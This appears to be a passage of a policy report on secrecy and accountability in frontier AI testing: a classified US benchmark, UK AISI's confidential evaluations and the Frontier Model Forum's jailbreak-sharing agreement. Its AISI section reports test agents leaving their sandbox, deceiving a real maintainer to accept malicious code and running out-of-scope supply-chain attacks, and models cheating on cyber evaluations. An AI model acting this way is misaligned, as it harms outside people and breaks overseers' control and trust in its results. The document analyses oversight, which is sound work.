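These reasons apply to the tasks, the answers and perhaps the threshold, but they don't easily extend to the procedure. A foreign spy would gain very little from learning how a developer submits a model, how long officials have to reply or whether the developer can appeal. The government also publishes its procedures for classifying information, including who may classify it and how to challenge a classification, without revealing the secrets.

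Hickok compares the system with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria or leaves records that courts and independent experts can later examine. She notes that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. The comparison is imperfect because AI tests can produce information that helps someone attack infrastructure such as a power station, which drug trials seldom do. However, publishing a review's criteria is much less risky than publishing its test questions.

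### One agency that sets and applies the standard

A stronger criticism is that testing errors could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the secret benchmark has 50 hacking tasks and a model becomes covered if it solves 20. Heron solves 21, so it is covered. If the testers wrongly counted two failures as successes, its true score is 19, and the developer has delayed a release unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. The early version of o1 that CAISI tested had faulty tool use, and a similar fault might make a model fail three or four tasks it could otherwise solve. A model with a true score of 22 would then score only 18 or 19 and could go on general release with no government review.

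The real benchmark's size and threshold are secret, but any pass mark has this problem with scores close to it. CAISI and UK AISI tested Sonnet and o1 separately, so readers at least had two sets of results to compare. The order does not require the NSA to get a second opinion on a score. The developer may learn its result, but it could not tell from the total alone which tasks the testers had marked wrongly.

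The NSA is probably the agency best able to design such tests. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it intercepts foreign communications and could use a model that finds software flaws. Designating more models as covered would give it early access to more of them. In the 1980s, the NSA reviewed cryptography papers at the same time as journal referees, and authors could publish despite its objections. Nobody outside government has an equivalent role in the new system.

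### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) proposes two changes that would keep the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. NIST would consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

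The research centres have the skills and secure facilities needed for the assessment, and they have already worked on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services after an outside assessment.

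An assessor of this kind could have caught the marking errors in the Heron example, but it is less clear that it could have told anyone outside about them. It would be independent of the developers but much less so of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres and would appoint the assessors. A centre that found a serious fault in the NSA's benchmark would be criticising part of its own sponsor, and it would need permission to publish anything drawn from classified work.

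Two additions would help. A centre sponsored by another department, such as Energy, could do the assessment, although it would still be a government contractor. The assessor could also publish one unclassified sentence per review saying whether it agreed with the NSA's result. A statement of disagreement would give an adversary almost no technical information, and Congress would know where to ask questions.

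The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add delay and expense but considers both manageable. A centre could do much of the work early by checking the tasks and marking rules once and reusing that work for later models. It would still have to check each model's results. If that took ten days of a 30-day window, the government's own testers would have only 20 days unless they worked at the same time as the centre.

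Publishing criteria for trusted partners would take less work and could happen sooner. NIST might require a partner to operate critical infrastructure, to have staff who can repair the flaws a model finds, and to keep the model secure. A rural hospital that was refused access could see which condition it had failed to meet. A hostile government would learn what kinds of organisation had early access, but it could probably guess that already. Partners' names could stay confidential, so publishing the criteria would not reveal the customer lists that the government is protecting in court.

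## Confidential access and public reporting at the UK AI Security Institute

White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in the summer of 2026, but its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), continued to publish. AISI tests many of the same models, often before release, and in 2026 it published several results that the developers would probably have preferred to keep private. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and is not a regulator. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so, like CAISI, it depends on voluntary cooperation.

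### How the institute gets access

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is a published example of these arrangements. Google DeepMind offers AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models, and the two sides agree to exchange technical information about what such models can do. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. It has no clause on confidentiality or publication, and its only rule about data is that both sides will obey privacy law. It does not affect "existing or future binding agreements", so a nondisclosure agreement may also apply, but the memorandum does not mention one.

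OpenAI likewise calls its arrangement with AISI a voluntary agreement. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) sets out what the institute wants from developers. AISI asks for the version of the model that the company plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards, give the model extra training, talk regularly with the company's own testers, and see their results.

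Testing time matters as much as access to the model. AISI's lightest round of testing is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The most thorough round, with outside specialists and sometimes studies of human volunteers, can take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore leaves time only for the lightest round.

AISI staff work in groups with named membership lists, and each group sees only what it needs. Every major AI company and every pre-release test has a code name. AISI also wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its test questions, because a company that kept them could prepare its next model for the test. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell developers about findings related to national security, so a developer may not hear everything AISI has learned about its model.

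### The British marking OFFICIAL

British markings do not match American ones. The UK has three levels, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and OFFICIAL covers most routine government work. An OFFICIAL document would be unclassified in the American system. Officials can add SENSITIVE to an OFFICIAL document that needs tighter handling, and a document marked this way is the nearest British equivalent of controlled unclassified information.

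The British marking is easier to apply than the American one because it depends on an official's judgement of the likely harm. A British official can mark a set of hazardous virology questions, for which the American registry has no obvious category. AISI does not name the marking it uses, but says its evaluations follow the government's procedures for commercially sensitive information, along with extra measures of its own.

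### What the institute says it will publish

When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* to make the institute's work "available to the world". Three months later, the institute wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it would keep the details of its methods confidential and aim to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

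AISI shares more with some readers than it publishes. According to a UK government factsheet, its findings inform its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and its counterparts abroad. Developers also receive AISI's results before release.

Neither the 2024 policy nor the Google memorandum explains whether a developer can delay a report or have part of it removed. The restriction on proprietary information gives companies a reason to ask, and they know better than AISI what counts as proprietary. The publication dates don't show whether developers can do this. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI may have agreed to wait for the launch, or it may just have needed that time to write the report. But in August, it took only a week to publish an unflattering account of two companies'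 models.

### April: the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI reported on the model's hacking ability later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of the two kinds of test it covers is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

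The second kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must attack in many connected steps. AISI estimates that its 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control technology. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the model got stuck in ordinary computer systems before reaching the control technology. The warning was sensible, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported in May that a newer version had completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

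AISI acknowledged that the ranges in the April test had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The post left out the exercises, the transcripts and the specific weaknesses that the model exploited. It also left out the number of exercises, which would have been harmless to publish. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but readers can't calculate a similar range for the 73% because AISI gave only the number of runs per exercise.

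### August: 122 runs with internet access

In July AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with live internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block help with hacking) switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour, and on 4 August it published its *Incident Report* and a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service.

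Some of the AI agents had gone beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to persuade the person in charge of a public software project to accept malicious code. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
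| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but two problems make the comparison less reliable. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI says the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

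AISI publicly acknowledged that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, had no system for monitoring the test in real time, and had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. Its post does not identify the software project, the people involved or the other five models.

Unusually for a confidential test, some of the evidence was outside AISI's control, because the agents had acted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* adds that OpenAI confirmed the findings. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind, which protected other users but means that sceptical readers can no longer examine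 it.

Anthropic said it would assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself, and AISI planned to work with METR on an independent review, though they had not yet settled its scope. AISI also looked for earlier cases it might have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

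### September: GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In its next test of this kind, AISI gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security test on a simulated internet, with the cyber classifiers off. It measured how often the model attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

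There are two reasons for caution about the 29.2% figure. AISI's main worry was that the model might have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. A critic could say that the test had given a sort of permission, although Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission.

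OpenAI reports that, across all its own alignment tests, Astra breaks security and safety rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the closest thing to a public disagreement over any of the three reports. OpenAI's and AISI's findings could both be true, because OpenAI reports an overall result from many tests, while AISI looked for one kind of failure. Checking this would require running both sets of tests on the same version of Astra to see which kinds of violation had become rarer and which more common.

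### What an outsider can check

AISI gives away much of its software, including dozens of ready-made tests, the Inspect program for running evaluations, and Transect, a newer tool for following what an agent did during a long run. A university team could use these to build similar tests. But it could not rerun the three tests described above, because it would need both AISI's tasks and a model with the developer's filters switched off. There is no public sign that anyone outside AISI has reproduced them.

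Seeing the transcripts would help readers of AISI's reports most. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the hidden data by exploiting a fault in the test, its score overstates its hacking skill, and only someone who reads the transcripts is likely to notice. AISI reads them, but readers of its reports have to trust that it caught the cheating before it calculated the scores.

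Before it receives a model, AISI writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the kind of headline claim it expects to make, and its research directors and external advisers review this plan. Like preregistration in medical trials, this makes it harder to choose a convenient measure afterwards. But AISI picks the advisers itself, and its plans are not public, whereas those for medical trials normally are. AISI could publish each plan after the model's release, with the tasks removed, so that readers could compare it with the final report.

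Outside specialists also helped with AISI's most recent cyber range, Zero Energy, which imitates a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI disclosed in its report of 1 December that a badly configured router had given the models a better starting position than intended. Outsiders would have had almost no chance of discovering the fault without that disclosure.

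### Reasons for secrecy, and the objections

AISI keeps its methods confidential mainly to stop anyone from manipulating the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. The tests also draw on sensitive knowledge of how attackers work, and AISI's staff learn how to remove a model's safeguards. Even an outline of a method may now be riskier to share. In October 2026 AISI reported on whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. That ability would make it harder to control who gets such tools.

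These reasons apply to the tests themselves, but they don't explain why the number of expert exercises was missing in April. AISI could presumably also state in each report whether the developer had asked for changes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected more broadly. Its 2024 paper *Safety first?* argues that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It calls for legal powers to replace voluntary access, and for tests of AI in particular uses, run with the relevant sector regulators. AISI had already said that it does not aim to call any system safe and that it provides only a secondary check. That description is honest, but it supports much of the Institute's objection, because no independent body gives the public a primary check. Legal powers would let AISI publish without worrying about losing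 access to the next model, but they would not make it publish more unless Parliament also required reports.

AISI's closeness to the companies is a related concern. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces shared data and joint publications with a company whose models AISI tests. Joint research probably makes AISI's staff better at their work, but it also gives them something to lose in a dispute with the company.

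The August incident meant that AISI had to investigate itself. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). AISI reported the mistake promptly and in detail, but it also chose which facts to include, so METR's review would be worth having.

### Sharing with other national institutes

AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. When the network's members first met in November 2024, they committed to sharing research findings, the results of domestic evaluations, their approaches to interpreting tests, and technical tools, all "as appropriate". They have since run joint tests, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. According to AISI, they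 met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common testing practices.

Agreements between two countries can go further. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models as well as research, and they jointly tested Sonnet and o1 later that year. Britain's newer agreement with Australia appears to be more limited. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes sharing expertise on new capabilities and risks and on good testing practice. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time.

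Sharing is easiest when no company has supplied anything in confidence. In July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and found it behind the leading American models. Officials had reportedly already told CAISI to stop publishing. Either someone in Washington approved an exception or the instruction did not cover work that a partner published, but in both cases CAISI's findings reached the public through AISI's website.

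A model supplied in confidence is harder to share. Suppose the developer of Heron 200, the imaginary model from earlier, lets AISI test a version without safeguards. AISI could tell its Australian colleagues that the best models now outscore working virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and send them advice on designing such a test. It would need to be more certain that it was allowed to share before naming Heron or passing on the developer's documents, because the company agreed to deal with one government and might not trust another's security or public records laws. The Google memorandum does not authorise AISI to pass such material abroad. An Australian scientist who doubted the finding would therefore have to ask Heron's developer for access, and the developer could refuse.

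## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The people best equipped to check a developer's finding often work for its competitors, which have similarly capable models and staff who test them every day. In March 2025, six developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, agreed on terms for telling one another about dangers in their models. So far the agreement covers only Forum members. xAI, which lets CAISI test its models, is not a member.

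Since its launch in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum has had a mandate to build secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. It began informally, helping to notify researchers at other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats to its models. Meanwhile, it spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the firms could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that every member signed the resulting agreement. The agreement is voluntary, and nothing the Forum has published obliges a member to share any particular finding.

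### What members may share, and for what purpose

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or openings for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. Threats are unauthorized attempts to access or manipulate a model, along with details of who is responsible and how they operate. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as developing biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

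Some types of information shared under the agreement are more commercially valuable to a rival than others. A jailbreak report mostly reveals a weakness in a competitor's defences, but a report on a capability of concern may reveal how good an unreleased model is and how testers got the best performance from it, which could help the recipient build a stronger model.

The agreement limits what recipients may do with shared information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses. Most entries include a phrase such as "for safety and security purposes only".

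### Following one report to a rival

Suppose the developer of Heron 200, the imaginary model from earlier, belongs to the Forum. Its testers find a way past Heron's safeguards that works on hazardous questions in almost any subject. They suspect it would also work on Kestrel, a rival's model with similar defences. The finding fits the first category, so they send it through the Forum's channel to Kestrel's developer. They can include the actual prompts, because the Forum lets members share "artifacts related to jailbreaks".

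| Permitted use | What Kestrel's developer could do with the report |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Check whether known attackers are using the method |
| Safe development of models | Create training examples that teach Kestrel to resist it |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if the method spreads |
| Model evaluations | Try it on Kestrel and add it to future tests |
| Safeguards | Repair the filters that it gets past |
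| Safety research | Study why similar defences fail in the same way |
| Safety guidance development | Change the company's internal rules for releasing models |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Flag conversations that resemble the method |
| Vulnerability assessments | Look for the same weakness in its other systems |

An engineer reading the report might also notice that the way the testers laid out their requests makes a model better at long mathematical problems. Using that layout to raise Kestrel's mathematics scores would fall outside all nine uses, because it would improve the product's general performance and have nothing to do with safety. A sales team's use of the report to tell customers that Heron is easy to break would also fall outside them.

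Other cases are harder to judge. Kestrel's filters may refuse too many harmless biology questions, and Heron's examples could help engineers distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately. The list allows this work on safeguards, but the change would also make Kestrel more pleasant to use and easier to sell. The Forum's summary does not cover changes that serve both purposes.

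Heron's developer would also have trouble detecting a breach. An engineer who has learned the trick cannot forget it, and if Kestrel's next version is better at mathematics, nobody outside the company could tell why. A recipient could reduce the risk by limiting such reports to its safety staff. The Forum says it aims to bring together the teams that build technical solutions to these risks, but it has not said whether the agreement requires any separation between those teams and the people who train commercial models.

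The small membership makes leaks less likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, as in the bird flu example, the chance of at least one leak among five recipients would be about 5%.

 

Expansion to more developers would raise that figure, as would wide circulation inside each firm.

### When a shared finding becomes an incident

If criminals discover the same method and use it to cause harm, Heron's developer may have to notify a government. The Forum treats this kind of notification as separate from information sharing. In its brief, information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and each party both gives and receives. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, generally because a law or an order requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it. In slides for a NIST workshop two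 days after the brief, the Forum wrote that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

The Forum advises against rules under which taking part in a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. Such rules would lead firms to share less, including the near misses and early warnings that the Forum most wants them to exchange voluntarily. This advice makes sense for a flaw that a firm's own testers found before it harmed anyone. But it leaves the firms to judge which events are minor, so all six could know about a serious near miss without any government knowing. Lawmakers could avoid both problems with a rule that telling the Forum about an event neither creates a duty to report it nor removes an existing one.

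### Results after the first year

On 16 February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared information in all three categories. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests in biology or cybersecurity that could help either a legitimate user or an attacker. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

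The Forum planned to expand its information sharing in three main ways. It would try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other developers of advanced models. It would build further channels with governments and others where needed. It would also distribute tools and resources that could help the wider field but were too sensitive to publish. The last plan might eventually give a university laboratory access to test material it could not otherwise see, though the Forum has not explained how it would choose recipients.

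Outsiders cannot check most of this. The Forum has published the categories and permitted uses, but not the agreement's full text. It has not said what happens to a member that misuses a report, or who would investigate. It also has not said how many reports members exchanged, which firms sent them or how many led to a repair. The Forum has published no example comparable to OpenAI's account of CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. That account was also a company's version of events, but it described what the flaws were, the attack's success rate and how quickly OpenAI fixed the flaws.

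Firms using a voluntary channel could easily share a lot of convenient material and very little that embarrasses them. A firm gains much more from warning others about an attacker who is targeting everyone than from telling rivals that its newest model has a dangerous ability, especially just before a launch. A total that combined both kinds of report would not show whether firms ever disclosed dangerous abilities in their own models.

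The Forum could publish better figures without helping attackers. Each year, it could give the number of reports in each category, how many another member confirmed and how many led to a fix. It could also divide the jailbreaks by severity. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, similar to the one that security specialists use for software flaws. The ratings would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale.

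### The reporting tiers for biological evaluations

Ten days before it announced the agreement, the Forum published advice on reporting biological evaluations. The advice sorts the information into three tiers by audience.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, participants' expertise, main results, limitations and usually the models tested |
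| Trusted networks | Relevant agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Detailed methods and analysis, elicitation techniques, and full accounts of who might cause harm and how |
| Private disclosure | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and, when appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

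The results can move an item from one tier to another. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, unless that would direct attackers to one with an unfixed weakness. The Frontier Model Forum would still name models already available to the public, because this gives outside security experts a chance to reduce the danger. For an extremely severe threat, it would mostly withhold the full account even from trusted networks.

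Some of the Forum's advice would give readers more useful information at little risk. The Forum recommends that public reports include the human participants' scores, any concerns about whether the study was large enough to detect a real effect, and the limits on how far the findings apply. If a developer cannot describe its elicitation techniques, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours its staff spent on them, since a low score after 500 hours of work would be more reassuring than the same score after five.

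The tiers do not fit the agreement neatly. The Forum puts specific vulnerabilities in the private tier, which covers information that members should not share even within trusted networks, and those networks include other developers. Yet the agreement lets members send one another jailbreaks. The tiers and the agreement are probably compatible when a jailbreak works on several firms' models, because each firm then needs the details to protect its own. If the jailbreak worked only on Heron, the tiers would imply keeping it from Kestrel's developer until Heron's developer had fixed the vulnerability.

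The Forum calls its recommendations preliminary and "general rather than absolute", so they impose no duty. They also let the developer decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish, even though publishing it may hurt the developer's sales. Someone outside the company would see only that the report did not name the model.

### Using the channel against model copying

Bloomberg reported on 6 April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", a use that the Forum's announcements had not mentioned (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model, often far more cheaply than it could build an equally good model from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models, but the three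 firms objected to competitors, especially in China, distilling theirs in breach of the terms of service.

Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter. According to the longer text in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The article raises the concern that copies could take customers from the American firms by undercutting their prices. One unnamed source said US officials estimate the loss at billions of dollars in annual profit. The article also raises the concern that copies could lack safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping someone create a deadly pathogen.

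Commentators disagreed about which reason mattered more. *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, in the London business newspaper City AM, presented the effort as a defence of the firms' "commercial edge". An account from Fudan University in Shanghai referred to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation and noted that the American complaints came with arguments for restricting chip exports to China.

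The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, made the public safety case to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June. He explained that a copy acquires the original model's abilities but not its safeguards, and that if the copier releases it openly, anyone can misuse it (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also warned that foreign governments could use copied capabilities against the United States. CAISI's tests give the first argument some support, since even DeepSeek's most secure model was far easier to jailbreak than American ones. But the tests do not show that copying was the cause, because a developer that trained its model entirely on its own data could also neglect safeguards.

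Copying doesn't clearly fit any of the agreement's categories. The nearest is threats, which covers unauthorised access to a model. A customer who pays for access and then breaks the terms on using its answers might count, but that is a fairly generous reading. The agreement permits profiling "threat actors", but only for safety and security.

Suppose one company collects thousands of Heron's replies to customer complaints and trains a cheap service chatbot on them. Heron's developer loses business, but the public is in no more danger. Another company trains a model on Heron's advice about failed virology experiments and puts the model online for anyone to download. If the agreement covered only cases like the second, which is clearly about public safety, its scope would be easy to defend.

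In practice, the boundary is blurred because the signs of copying may look much the same in both cases. General reasoning ability is also useful for dangerous work, so a developer can argue that any large-scale copying matters for security. That argument has some force, but on its own it would make every attempt to build a cheaper competitor a security threat. A firm relying on it should be able to name the dangerous ability it expects the copy to gain and explain why downloadable models do not already provide it.

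A wrong accusation could also do more damage when firms share it. If Heron's developer mistakes a university's large research project for copying and warns the other firms, the researchers might lose access to several leading models at once. The Forum has not described any way for them to find out why or to object.

The firms have billions of dollars at stake, so they would have good reason to cooperate even if copies posed no danger to the public. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share a finding that only made them look bad.

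### Antitrust law and the missing guidance

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Exchanging information is often lawful, but it can help competitors raise prices or limit output together. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, gives the example of Agri Stats, a data service for meat processors. Agri Stats recently settled a Justice Department case alleging that its reports enabled producers to charge more and supply less.

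Courts assess most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. The Justice Department (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issued joint guidelines on such cooperation in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement. On 23 February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC acknowledged that the withdrawal had "left the industry without guidance in this important area". DOJ (2026) later extended the comment deadline to 21 May.

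The most relevant official text is a statement on cybersecurity that the two agencies issued in April 2014. It says that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Information about prices, costs, output, customers or business strategy is more sensitive. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, calls the statement a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and threats, but cautions that discussions of model capabilities and release dates come closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

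On that reading, the Heron jailbreak is fairly safe to share. A report that an unreleased model has a capability of concern is riskier, since it reveals to competitors how advanced the model is and perhaps that its developer will have to delay it. Reports about copying raise a different problem, because a suspected copier is usually a customer and may also be a cheaper competitor. One firm can warn another about an account and let that firm decide what to do, but a joint agreement to cut the account off would be harder to defend.

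The debate intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said his company had been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

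Much of this argument concerned an agreement to slow down, which restricts output far more directly than a warning about a jailbreak. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. In November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

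Others want firmer protection. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that legal uncertainty discourages safety cooperation and that Congress could copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for a "safe harbor", a description of conduct they would treat as lawful. But Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* summarises comments in which the attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and singled out information sharing as an area that needs attention.

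Federal guidance would not bind those states or private plaintiffs, though courts might find it persuasive. Private claims are a real risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow AI progress.

The Forum could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter without waiting for general guidance. In such a letter, the department tells a company whether it currently expects to challenge a specific plan. The department normally publishes these letters, so the request might also give the public a better description of the agreement. An exemption for anything labelled "safety" would be much broader than the Forum needs to exchange jailbreaks, and it would remove a useful check on the copying work.

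### Export controls and Meserole's request

The bird flu scientists found that US export rules could restrict a private exchange of details that anyone was free to publish. Forum members could face the same problem because Google DeepMind is based in London and the other firms employ many foreign nationals. Most jailbreaks are probably not controlled technology, but a report that includes a model's detailed advice on a chemical weapon might be. A cautious lawyer could remove the transcripts that the recipient needs to check the finding.

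In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He considered guidance on adversarial distillation especially valuable, which suggests that the Forum was unsure what it could legally share on that subject. He also wanted to know when information that companies voluntarily give the government might become public. Eight days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, so members had good reason to take the export control question seriously.

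Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than create entirely new ones. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it stands to benefit from that advice. Trusted relationships do take time to build, but the existing channels leave out most people who might disagree with their members.

### Whether rivals can be good critics

A competitor acting as referee might exaggerate a flaw in Heron to damage the product, or say nothing about it in the hope of similar treatment later. All six members also benefit if customers and legislators believe that advanced AI is safe enough to sell. They hire from the same small pool of researchers, so they may overlook the same mistakes.

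Competing developers are among the few who have the skill and the models to test a claim. If Heron's developer believes its jailbreak is general, Kestrel's developer can try it the same day on versions of Kestrel with different safeguards. The method would be less general than the testers thought if it failed, but if it worked, Kestrel's developer would have confirmed the warning and would have a reason to act on it, whatever it thought of its competitor's motives.

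Independent researchers often have less influence. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many developers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which he co-wrote, says that laboratories listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. But outsiders can publish comparisons that the firms might prefer to avoid. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably.

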